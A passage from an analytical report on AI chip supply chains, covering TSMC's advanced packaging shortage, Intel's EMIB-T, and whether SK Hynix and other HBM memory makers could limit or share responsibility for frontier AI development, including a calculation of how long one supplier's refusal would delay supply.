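The real numbers are lower because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. A customer that moved from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles would need about 73 per cent more wafers for the same number of packages. Each package would contain more computing power, which would offset at least part of that increase, but doubling capacity would not necessarily double the number of accelerators. A larger package that fails also wastes more good silicon. TSMC says over 98 per cent of its 5.5-reticle packages work.

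Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If testing takes four times as long, the same daily output needs four times as many testers. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed so much testing that testers were in short supply, and that TSMC was investing more in testers.

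Some tools take up to eight months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and prove that they work, which makes it harder to respond to a sudden rise in orders. TSMC usually uses its size to bargain for discounts or extra features, but in 2026 it reportedly ordered at existing prices to be sure of getting the tools. According to Tom's Hardware, Cliff Hou, a senior operations executive at TSMC, said that the company's forecast of the equipment it would need had nearly doubled by July. That forecast covers the whole company, so it does not show how much of the increase was for packaging.

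New buildings take longer to add than new machines. In July 2026, TSMC said it was building 13 chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next several years. It has also broken ground on packaging plants in Arizona. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, citing The Register, reports that the Arizona plants are not expected to open until 2029. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in carrying out the company's expansion plans. The shortage could continue even if he is right, because the planned expansion may be smaller than demand.

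In October 2026, TrendForce reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent, citing supply-chain sources and local media. The increase remains unconfirmed. It would be consistent with a shortage but weak evidence of its severity, because TSMC's costs are also rising. Wei had already told analysts that inflation was making tools more expensive.

### Intel's EMIB-T

Analysts asked Wei about Intel's EMIB-T in both July and October. EMIB, short for "embedded multi-die interconnect bridge", uses small silicon bridges instead of a silicon interposer that lies beneath every chip. Intel sets the bridges, which contain the finest wiring, into cavities in the package substrate and mounts the chips on top so that neighbouring chips overlap the same bridge. Data passes between a processor and an HBM stack through the bridge, while the substrate's coarser wiring carries most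 other connections.

EMIB also doesn't use the moulded interposer that holds the bridges in CoWoS-L. The T in EMIB-T stands for through-silicon vias, which let power go straight up through a bridge to the chips above it. In earlier versions of EMIB, power had to travel around the bridges. The direct path helps with HBM4, which has more connections than earlier memory and needs a steadier power supply.

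Leaving out the interposer saves silicon and avoids some expensive failures. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) lists high costs, thick packages, yield risk and the cost of scrapped parts among the drawbacks of silicon interposers. But EMIB-T makes the substrate harder to produce, because the substrate has to be large and flat, with bridges positioned precisely inside it, even though its materials expand more than silicon when heated. Intel (2026) said in July that it was increasing its investment in substrates as well as equipment and cleanrooms.

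Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that EMIB-T orders were growing and that the process was meeting its yield and reliability targets, according to Asianet Newsable. Intel was preparing to increase production for products that customers would launch in 2027. In October, Wei said he did not believe anyone but TSMC could manufacture five-reticle packages in volume, and called TSMC's yields excellent. Each was promoting his own product, and neither gave figures outsiders could check. Counterpoint Research still puts TSMC ahead in volume production and maturity. It thinks Intel's chances depend on delivering on time, solving problems with heat and integration, and winning a major partner, such as Google or a leading memory maker.

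### How much other firms could package

Based on Intel's plans, the analysts cited by UDN expect EMIB-T to reach the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. They expect TSMC's rivals, including the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor, to reach the equivalent of 110,000 by the end of 2028. UDN reports that demand is also growing rapidly at UMC and Vanguard International Semiconductor, two Taiwanese chipmakers that supply interposers.

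These figures may overlap. UDN counts Intel among TSMC's rivals at the start of the article, but names only ASE and Amkor when it gives the 110,000 figure. The total for 2028 therefore depends on whether that figure already includes Intel.

| End of 2028 (wafers per month) | If the 110,000 includes Intel | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| All others | 110,000 | 150,000–155,000 |
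| TSMC's share | 70% | about 63% |

TSMC has contracted with Amkor for CoWoS-compatible packaging in the United States, which The Vanguard USA expects to begin in 2028. The analysts may also have counted this capacity under both companies, in which case the real total is smaller than the two columns combined. Capacity that Amkor has promised to TSMC is also of limited use to a customer trying to avoid TSMC.

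Figures for TSMC's current market share are scarce. Akimitsu's concentration score for advanced packaging implies that the largest firm had about 90 per cent of the market. A fall from that level to between 63 and 70 per cent would be large, but Akimitsu and UDN's analysts may have defined the market differently.

TSMC's contract with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will add less independent capacity than its $2 billion value suggests. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries agreed to a five-year contract to make silicon interposers for TSMC at its factory in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries expects the factory to be the first American source of these parts, with volume production starting to increase in the first half of 2028. The companies have not disclosed how many interposers it will make.

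Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* points out that the agreement covers neither the machines that attach chips to the interposers nor final assembly and testing. The agreement is for CoWoS-S rather than CoWoS-L, the version in short supply in 2025. Each interposer has to match a particular processor and work in TSMC's process, so Nvidia could not expect a working accelerator if it took the interposers to another packaging company. The contract could free some of TSMC's machines for other work, but it makes GlobalFoundries a subcontractor.

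### How long TSMC will be hard to replace

Other suppliers could end the shortage long before they could replace TSMC. If TSMC reaches its reported target of 227,000 wafers a month in 2027 and still meets only 90 per cent of demand, as Counterpoint's estimate implies, demand would be about 252,000 and the shortfall about 25,000. Intel's projected 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month would cover most of that shortfall, but would replace less than a tenth of TSMC's output if TSMC stopped packaging altogether.

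By the end of 2028, the other firms' combined capacity would equal between 42 and 60 per cent of TSMC's, but most of those lines would already have customers. To fully replace TSMC's capacity, they would have to add another 260,000 wafers a month. TSMC added about 60,000 in 2026, on the higher estimate, and at that rate the expansion would take more than four years. Several companies building at once might go faster, especially if they could buy TSMC's machines, but they would be competing for the same tools and engineers.

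An individual customer can leave sooner. UDN reports that some are already testing suppliers outside TSMC, and a company designing an accelerator for 2028 can plan for EMIB-T from the start. Moving an existing product is much harder, because the package and the chips are designed together and the customer has to requalify the result. Most of the market seems unlikely to move quickly. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream packaging for AI chips through 2028, according to a September 2026 note listed by I-Connect007 (2026). TSMC will probably be hard to replace until at least 2029, although some of its customers may have a workable alternative from 2027.

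### What TSMC decides as a packager

When packaging limits output, TSMC's decisions about how much capacity to build affect how many accelerators can be made. It could slow the growth of AI computing by expanding less, without refusing any customer, but it has spent heavily on expansion. According to AllMind's *TSM Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), TSMC set aside about 10 per cent of its 2024 budget of $30 billion to $32 billion, or roughly $3 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. For 2026, it allotted the same group 10 to 20 per cent of $60 billion to $64 billion, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion. When an analyst asked in July for a separate packaging figure, Wei declined to give one, explaining that the company moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck.

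TSMC checks customers' requests before deciding how much to build. Wei said that each customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because competing companies all expect to win the same business. TSMC therefore talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers. It also checks the progress of their data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. This gives TSMC fairly detailed knowledge of where accelerators are going. The checks Wei described are commercial, and he did not mention asking what the buyers would train on the chips or how safely.

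A shortage also forces TSMC to decide how to divide its capacity among customers. Suppose two customers each want 60,000 wafers a month and TSMC can package 100,000. It could give each 50,000, or fill one order and leave the other with 40,000. Total output is the same either way, so the decision does little to slow AI as a whole, but it can determine which chip designer, and indirectly which AI developer, gets ahead. TSMC does not publish its rules for dividing CoWoS capacity.

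In October 2026, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers that chose Intel's EMIB-T and then could not get enough of it. Wei first said he was trying to avoid a direct answer, then said that TSMC would help, and that his first priority was for customers' products to reach the market smoothly. TSMC does not seem to intend to punish customers for trying Intel. But if its lines are full when they return, it can help them only by using capacity it has kept in reserve or by making other customers wait.

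Packaging's share of revenue helps explain TSMC's decisions about outsourcing. It was slightly over 10 per cent in 2025, and managers expected it to reach the low teens in 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Most of the rest comes from making chips. If TSMC cannot package a customer's processors, it may lose the much larger sale of the wafers they are made from. Wei gave this as his reason for welcoming EMIB-T in July. He sounded more competitive in October, when, as 张 reports, he said he had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC evidently prefers to do the packaging itself, but would rather Intel did it than have it left undone.

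This incentive works against using packaging as leverage. A company that wanted to attach safety conditions to its packaging would have the most leverage while customers had no other supplier. TSMC has been trying to end that situation since 2023 by building more plants, hiring subcontractors and welcoming a competitor. It can still set terms for work it passes to Amkor or GlobalFoundries, because it places the orders, but as a packager it would have no such control over a customer that took its processors to Intel.

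## SK Hynix and its direct dealings with AI developers

SK Hynix develops memory jointly with Nvidia and has also dealt directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. It knows a good deal about who uses its memory, though nothing public suggests that it knows what developers will train with it. This makes it a good test of the argument, which a memory maker could make, that it is too remote to know what its product is for. The argument is based on the usual supply chain, in which a memory maker normally sells to a chip designer, which sells accelerators to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer.

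### From graphics cards to Nvidia's largest memory partner

SK Hynix launched its first HBM chips in 2013 for gaming graphics cards, according to Fortune's *Nvidia wants South Korea's SK hynix to work faster* (2024), but by November 2024 the connection with AI was obvious. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said Nvidia's Jensen Huang had asked for HBM4 six months sooner than planned. A month earlier, SK Hynix had said it was on course to deliver twelve-layer HBM4 in the second half of 2025. Huang told an AI summit in Seoul by video that AI "still requires higher-performance memory". Chey said Nvidia wanted more HBM with each year's chips, and called this a "happy challenge".

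Nvidia does not seem to have received large quantities of HBM4 early. In October 2025, SK hynix (2025) expected to begin shipments in the last quarter of that year, as originally scheduled. *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026), which cites the Korean outlet The Bell, says mass-production shipments to Nvidia reportedly began only at the end of June 2026. Companies use "shipment" for anything from early batches to full production, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Huang's request is therefore weak evidence that SK Hynix sped up AI development, but much better evidence that the company knew what the memory was for and why it was urgent, because Nvidia had explained both.

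The two companies became closer in June 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear partnership to develop memory around its plans for future products, including the Vera Rubin AI supercomputers, PCs and robots. A partner in joint development has to know more, and earlier, about the machines its memory will go into than a company selling a standard part, which can learn what its customer needs from the published standard. In the announcement, Huang said the memory would support uses "from frontier model training to agentic and physical AI". Chey's statement appeared beside Huang's, so SK Hynix can hardly say it was unaware that frontier training was one of the uses. The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* quotes Huang the next day calling SK "our largest memory partner".

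In a further announcement in July, NVIDIA (2026) described plans with SK Group worth more than $500 billion, set out in letters of intent. SK Hynix would supply and help develop memory over the long term. SK Telecom, another company in the group, would build data centres in South Korea with up to 2 gigawatts of capacity, using Vera Rubin accelerators that contain SK Hynix's HBM4. The first data centre is due to open in 2027. If the plans go ahead, SK Group will both make memory for accelerators and rent accelerators out, so part of it would join the cloud companies that already feature in debates about responsibility. SK Hynix would not automatically learn what SK Telecom knows about its tenants, but Chey speaks for the whole group and has promoted both projects.

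### SK Hynix's position in October 2026

The AI boom has transformed the company's finances. In 2023, it lost 9.1 trillion won because of a glut of memory, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share listing. For the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix (2026) reported record revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion), more than in the whole of 2025, and a record operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, or 80 per cent of revenue. Net profit fell by 58 per cent from the previous quarter, when large gains from outside the main business had lifted it above operating profit.

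HBM accounted for only part of these results. The company also credited a large increase in sales of DDR5 for servers. Some of that memory goes into AI data centres, but it has many other uses. The revenue table in the company's prospectus does not separate HBM from other DRAM.

SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including leading cloud companies. The agreements typically last five years and let prices move with the market within an agreed range. They cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also expects to invest significantly more in 2027, when the first phase of its new factory complex at Yongin enters full operation.

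Even so, SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It argues that AI investment is spreading from a few companies to ordinary businesses and governments, while advanced memory is difficult to make and new factories take years to build. This is a seller's forecast about its own market, and the industry's record calls for caution. The prospectus describes earlier periods when new factories opened just as demand weakened, and warns that some customers may be ordering ahead because they fear a shortage. Investors have doubts too. *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that the company's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even after rising 11 per cent on the day of the results.

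SK Hynix said on its earnings call that its HBM and other DRAM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting both signed agreements and demand still under discussion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The company said the volumes under negotiation reflected customers' actual purchasing plans and were very likely to become orders. That may be true, but it has announced signed long-term agreements for only somewhat more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and its release gives no figure for 2029. Some reports went further than the company did. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), for example, said that customers had already reserved all of its HBM and other DRAM through 2029.

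SK Hynix still seems free to negotiate over a substantial part of its output, so it could attach new conditions to those sales. If it had sold everything through 2029, it could do so only by reopening or breaking contracts. According to Mediafax, the company says demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver. The uncommitted share of HBM may be smaller than the overall figures suggest, because those figures cover all the company's products. It may be especially small for 2027, given that SK Hynix had finished negotiating its 2026 HBM supply by late October 2025.

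### The approaches from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president and the heads of Samsung and SK in Seoul. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025), Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced that January.

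Reports of the deal gave a figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month but disagreed about what it meant. Capital Brief, relaying a statement from OpenAI, described it as a target for the two companies' production. Tom's Hardware described it as the level OpenAI's demand could reach, which it estimated at about 40 per cent of all DRAM output. Sun (2025) called it demand for HBM and put it at more than double the industry's capacity. The two comparisons are compatible if Sun's refers only to HBM capacity. But the wafers were probably not all for HBM, and Tom's Hardware expected the deal to include ordinary DDR5 as well.

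None of these reports describes a firm order. A letter of intent usually records what the parties hope to agree on and does not oblige either to buy or sell. The companies do not seem to have published prices, delivery dates or the division of work between Samsung and SK Hynix, and neither SK Hynix nor OpenAI appears to have announced a binding contract since. SK Hynix does not name its 14 long-term customers in its October 2026 release, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them.

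In July 2026, Chey revealed at an AI event in San Francisco that Anthropic had asked SK Hynix for supplies to make its own chips (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on stage with him. Chey thought it remarkable that an AI developer wanted to make chips. The request was presumably for HBM. The amount Anthropic asked for and whether SK Hynix agreed do not seem to be public.

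The two approaches may not have led to any deliveries. Even if both did, the developers would still need someone to make the processors and package them with the memory. But a developer that designs its own accelerator can choose its memory supplier, as Nvidia does now, and that supplier knows from the start whose models the memory will serve. SK Hynix gained some of this knowledge merely by receiving the requests. In these two cases, it can no longer say that the chip designer stood between it and the developer.

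### Three kinds of knowledge

A memory maker might know three things about how its product is used: that its HBM goes into AI accelerators, which developers receive those accelerators, and what a particular training run will do. The claim to be too remote is much more plausible for the third than for the first.

SK Hynix knows that its HBM goes into AI accelerators, and it uses this to attract investors. Lee (2026), in *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*, reports that its prospectus opened by calling the company a "full-stack AI memory creator". The prospectus also lists its "critical role in the AI era" first among its competitive strengths. SK Hynix knows from Nvidia that frontier training is one of several uses for its HBM. It probably cannot tell how much is used for training, because the same accelerators also run finished models, and a given stack might only ever be used for that,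 for example in a customer-service chatbot.

SK Hynix knows less about which developers receive the accelerators. It knows its few very large customers, one of which provided 23.9 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and it knows that OpenAI and Anthropic have sought its memory. But when it sells a stack to Nvidia, it may not know which cloud company will buy the finished accelerator, and that company can rent the same accelerator to several developers in a year.

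The company could probably find out more by asking. It told investors in October that it checks customers' finances, access to funding and supply-chain readiness before deciding how much capacity to build, much as TSMC checks the progress of data centres. According to the prospectus, its chief financial officer also reviews every major account at least once a year to set credit limits. In September 2020, SK Hynix stopped selling to Huawei because of a US rule that covered parts for use in any Huawei product as well as direct sales. A supplier cannot be confident of obeying such a rule without some idea of where its parts end up.

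SK Hynix makes these checks to avoid unpaid bills, idle factories and legal penalties, and would not learn from them whether a developer tests its models properly. But since it already asks whether a data centre will be ready, it could also ask which developers will use the site. Not knowing is a weaker excuse when the company could have asked, although a customer might refuse to answer, and Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep its own customers' plans private.

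There is no evidence that SK Hynix knows what particular training runs will do, and it is unlikely to know, because memory sold today will be in use for years. A customer that signs a five-year agreement is buying memory for training runs that nobody has yet planned. Even developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training it. Nvidia and the cloud companies usually lack this knowledge too. If responsibility required it, hardly anyone except the developers could be responsible, and sometimes even they could not be.

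That requirement is too strict for a case about risk. A crane rental company can know that overloaded cranes kill people without knowing when or where an accident will happen. If it rents a crane to a builder despite having good reason to think the builder will overload it, the company is partly at fault for the accident that follows.

On the other hand, knowing that a product goes into AI cannot be enough to make a supplier responsible. The firms that sell concrete and electricity to data centres know that as well, and few people would hold them all responsible for the models that developers train there. SK Hynix differs because HBM has few other uses, and because the company helps design memory for particular AI systems and has heard directly from developers. These facts make it hard to treat its knowledge as incidental, but they do not show that, like the crane company, it knew of a danger.

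### What developers' warnings add

Warnings from AI developers are relevant to this gap in a supplier's knowledge. Developers know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, and they do not usually gain by telling the public that their own products might be dangerous.

Such warnings were not new in 2026. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When developers gave further public warnings in 2026, SK Hynix had much closer ties to them. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with it, and Anthropic had asked it for supplies. A supplier has more reason to take notice of a warning from a company that wants to buy from it.

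These warnings matter only for decisions the company makes after hearing them. A warning in 2026 cannot make SK Hynix blameworthy for memory it sold in 2024, although the 2023 statement might be relevant to those sales. Long contracts also limit how a supplier can respond to new information. If SK Hynix signs a five-year agreement and its customer issues an alarming warning six months later, it may have to keep delivering unless the agreement lets it stop. A company that expects more warnings therefore has a reason to consider, before it signs, whether the agreement would let it stop.

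A general warning also gives a supplier little to act on. If a developer says that frontier AI could be catastrophic, SK Hynix has a reason to ask how that developer manages the danger. But SK Hynix still would not know which sales would increase the danger, or whether refusing one customer would leave more memory for a less careful one. A warning about a particular system, or about a developer's failure to control its own models, would give the company a much stronger reason to act.

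SK Hynix might reply, with some justification, that the developers cannot be very worried, since they keep asking for more memory. A developer that warns of danger but continues to expand presumably thinks it can manage the danger or that its rivals would do worse, and it may also hope that its warnings will influence regulation. A memory maker has no special expertise to overrule that judgement. But if SK Hynix trusts a developer's judgement that the work is safe enough to continue, it should also take seriously the same developer's warning that the work is dangerous. After the warnings of 2026, it at least cannot reasonably say that nobody had raised the possibility of danger.

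### What SK Hynix's leaders have said about responsibility

In February 2025, after speaking at an industry dinner, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, wrote on social media that "our responsibilities have grown greater than ever" as AI advances. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwack No-jeong, President of SK Hynix, "AI Development, Semiconductor Industry's Heavy Responsibility"* (2025) reports that his speech was about the importance of semiconductors to the global economy and national security. He said the industry's obligation was to lead innovation, and was not referring to the risks of AI. The newspaper took him to mean that Korean chipmakers must respond more quickly to competition. Asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of low-cost models, he said that many such attempts would help AI to spread, which he evidently welcomed.

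Chey has talked mostly about increasing supply. In the July 2026 announcement with Nvidia, he said that competitiveness depends partly on "how much intelligence we can produce", and he presented the group's memory and data centres as a way for South Korea to produce more of it. These remarks were not about the dangers of AI, so they are weak evidence of what either man believes about those dangers.

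The prospectus is more informative because a company has to consider carefully what could go wrong before it publishes one. Its section on AI risks covers those from SK Hynix's own use of the technology, such as errors caused by flawed data, the loss of intellectual property and new regulations. Among the reasons spending on AI infrastructure might slow down, it mentions the state of the economy, disappointing returns and more efficient software, but not safety rules or a decision by developers to slow down for safety's sake. A prospectus describes risks to investors rather than to the public, so it is unlikely to discuss dangerous models at length. But if a serious accident led governments to restrict AI training, investors in a company so dependent on AI spending would lose money too.

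Where the prospectus does discuss the company's responsibility for dividing up scarce memory, it describes the danger that customers will not get enough. SK Hynix warns that they may turn to competitors or complain to governments, and that it may then face investigations and lawsuits.

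## Samsung, Micron and what one supplier's refusal would change

A memory maker that knows what its HBM is for can only partly defend selling it by arguing that a rival would supply the customer instead. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all have Nvidia's approval for their newest memory, but none has much spare capacity. On simple assumptions, losing Micron would set the world's HBM supply back by about seven months, and losing SK Hynix by about two years.

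### Who makes HBM in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned half of the world's HBM revenue, down from 64 per cent a year earlier. Samsung's share rose from 21 to 33 per cent in a single quarter as it shipped more of its latest products, as Jie reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). The figures below are all from Counterpoint Research, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

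| Period and measure | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026, revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April to June 2026, revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 2026 forecast, memory shipped | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| 2027 forecast, memory shipped | 39% | 40% | 21% |

The two forecasts come from 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. They are more useful than revenue for judging the effect of a refusal, because an accelerator needs a certain amount of memory whatever the price.

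Samsung may already have passed SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these estimates on export statistics for the Korean regions where each company makes or packages its HBM. Exports from SK Hynix's regions nearly doubled in September, so a small difference in when the companies recorded their sales could reverse the order.

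### Samsung's trouble with qualification

Samsung is the largest maker of DRAM, with 38 per cent of the market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 29 per cent for SK Hynix, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But its factories alone did not enable it to replace SK Hynix during the AI boom. Samsung struggled to increase its sales of HBM3-generation memory to Nvidia and used much of its HBM capacity to serve other chip designers, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026).

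TrendForce describes Samsung's entry into Nvidia's supply chain as late. Samsung had to change its HBM3E repeatedly, adjusting its manufacturing process and sending new samples to meet a major customer's packaging and system requirements, according to a summary on GII Research of a TrendForce report. The HBM3E eventually passed, but shipments were limited at first.

For HBM4, Samsung combined its newest DRAM process with a base die from its own 4-nanometre logic line. The memory reportedly reached 11 gigabits a second per line, about what Nvidia was asking for and above the 8 in the JEDEC standard. By late January 2026, Samsung had passed final tests at both Nvidia and AMD, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026). Samsung started mass production in February and four months later had reportedly sold more than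 $1 billion of HBM4.

SK Hynix had the opposite experience. In January, industry sources said it had won about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 orders and had run into no major problems in final testing. But in June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that trouble synchronising the memory's interface had pushed mass production into the third quarter.

A rival with plenty of factories can therefore fail to replace the leader for most of a product generation. But Samsung's jump of 12 percentage points in one quarter suggests that a rival can gain ground quickly once customers approve its product. If SK Hynix stopped selling HBM now, Samsung would already have approved HBM4, which it did not have when SK Hynix was building its lead.

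### Micron's growth

Micron has grown mainly in ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2026, it had 25 per cent of all DRAM revenue, one percentage point less than SK Hynix, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Its share of HBM revenue fell that quarter, when most of its HBM capacity was still making HBM3E and it had only a small part of Nvidia's HBM4 business. The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* cites estimates that SK Hynix had 60 to 70 per cent of the HBM4 orders for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Samsung 25 to 30 per cent, which leaves Micron with at most 15 per cent.

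A new Micron HBM plant in Hiroshima is not due to start production until 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). Micron also had less reason to hurry. In March, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said its other memory was earning higher margins than HBM, as TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) notes. The claim that someone else would supply holds only if a rival is both able and willing to do so, and in early 2026 that willingness depended on what customers would pay.

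### The refusal calculation

Suppose one maker, whose share of HBM supply is s, stops selling and closes its HBM lines. The other two are left supplying 1 − s of the old total. Assume that they have no spare capacity, that customers approve everything they make, and that their combined output grows by a fraction g each year. After t years, they supply (1 − s)(1 + g)^t of the old total. Setting this equal to 1 gives the time until supply regains its old level:

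t = ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(1 + g)

For a maker with 18 per cent of supply and growth of 40 per cent a year, the numerator is 0.198 and the denominator is 0.336, which gives 0.59 years, or about seven months.

| Share that withdraws | 20% growth | 40% growth | 60% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (Micron, HBM4 forecast for 2026) | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 32% (Samsung, all HBM in 2026) | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
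| 47% (SK Hynix, all HBM in 2026) | 3.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 54% (SK Hynix, HBM4 forecast for 2026) | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

The two HBM4 shares are Counterpoint forecasts from late 2025. The 54 per cent now looks too high, because SK Hynix's HBM4 was late.

Growth of 40 per cent is an illustration, but it is close to some current plans. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) cites industry estimates that Samsung's HBM output will rise from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027, an increase of 39 per cent. Memory shipments could grow faster than wafer output. Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027, and if that raised its market share from 32 to 40 per cent, as Counterpoint forecasts, the whole market would grow by 60 per cent.

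Even once the remaining makers had brought supply back to its old level, there would be less HBM than if no maker had withdrawn, because the maker that withdrew would also have been growing. If growth is the same either way, supply stays t years behind where it would have been. With 40 per cent annual growth and the loss of SK Hynix's 47 per cent share, HBM supply would not reach its expected early 2028 level until the start of 2030. To close the gap, the remaining makers would have to grow faster than they otherwise would. If they grew 60 per cent a year instead of 40, they would need about a year and a half to make up for the loss of an 18 per cent share, and nearly five years for 47 per cent.

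Fewer HBM stacks would mean proportionally fewer accelerators only if HBM was the binding input throughout.

Some customers would lose more than others at first. JPMorgan projected that SK Hynix would provide 54 per cent of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, so Nvidia would suffer most if SK Hynix withdrew. Samsung sells a larger share of its HBM to Google, Amazon, AMD and others. KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, expects these customers to take 65 per cent of Samsung's HBM in 2027. But customers that lost a supplier would bid for the remaining memory, which would shift some of the shortage to those with less money or weaker contracts.

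A two-year delay could be valuable if frontier AI is dangerous because developers are building it faster than anyone can learn to control it, but it would only postpone the danger if that danger is the same whenever a certain capability arrives. A supplier that relies on the defence has to claim either that the delay would be negligible, which is plausible for Micron and much less so for SK Hynix, or that delay has no value.

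### A small test in 2026

SK Hynix's trouble with HBM4 gives some evidence of how one supplier can replace another's output. By June, TrendForce had lowered its forecast of the company's HBM4 shipments for the year from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion and raised Samsung's from 3.5 billion to 4 billion, enough to make up for the whole shortfall (*Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy*, 2026).

This is weaker support for the defence than it seems. Samsung's forecast rose because its memory qualified early, which would probably have happened without SK Hynix's delay. Nvidia also needed less HBM4 than planned, because Rubin was late and the company relied more on its older Blackwell accelerators, which use HBM3E. And Samsung was replacing only half a billion gigabits, while the loss would have been eight or nine times as large if SK Hynix had withdrawn from HBM4 altogether.

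In November, there were reports that large shipments of Vera Rubin would slip into the first half of 2027. *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reports that people in the industry blamed both HBM supply and low substrate yields. If HBM supply was part of the cause, Samsung's extra output had not been enough to prevent the delay.

### What could shorten the delay

The calculation treats the withdrawing maker's factories as lost. If the owner sold them to a company that kept the staff and the customers' approvals, supply might hardly fall. A government could also take over the factories to keep them running. A supplier that wanted its refusal to last would therefore need some control over who owned the factories afterwards.

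SK Hynix would more likely keep its factories and use them for ordinary DRAM. That would lower the price of ordinary DRAM and raise that of HBM, encouraging rivals to convert lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which they have enough wafers to do. Samsung produces roughly 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, according to Herald Business, and uses about 180,000 of them for HBM. At its present output per wafer, it could replace SK Hynix's 47 per cent share of HBM by converting another 264,000 a month, slightly more than half of the wafers it uses for other memory. But it is expected to add only 70,000 in 2027, and at that rate the conversion would take almost four years. Micron could replace part of the lost supply, and both companies could convert faster if they could get the extra machines.

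Better yields could help sooner. In April, analysts put the yield of Samsung's DRAM dies for HBM4 below 60 per cent, and the company was aiming for 80 per cent. Going from 60 to 80 per cent would give it a third more good dies from the same wafers, although some would still fail during stacking.

Rivals could also invest more, but new factories would open too late to ease the early part of a shortage. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in March 2026 that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years, and Counterpoint expects the main planned factories to open in 2028 at the earliest. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company with 9 per cent of the DRAM market, could eventually become a fourth large supplier. Counterpoint is watching how much of the money from CXMT's share listing goes into HBM.

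Chip designers could respond faster by using less memory in each accelerator. In August, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make more of its HBM4 in stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). A Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4, but would have 192 GB with the same number of eight-die stacks. Each accelerator would need a third fewer DRAM dies, so the same supply would be enough for 50 per cent more accelerators.

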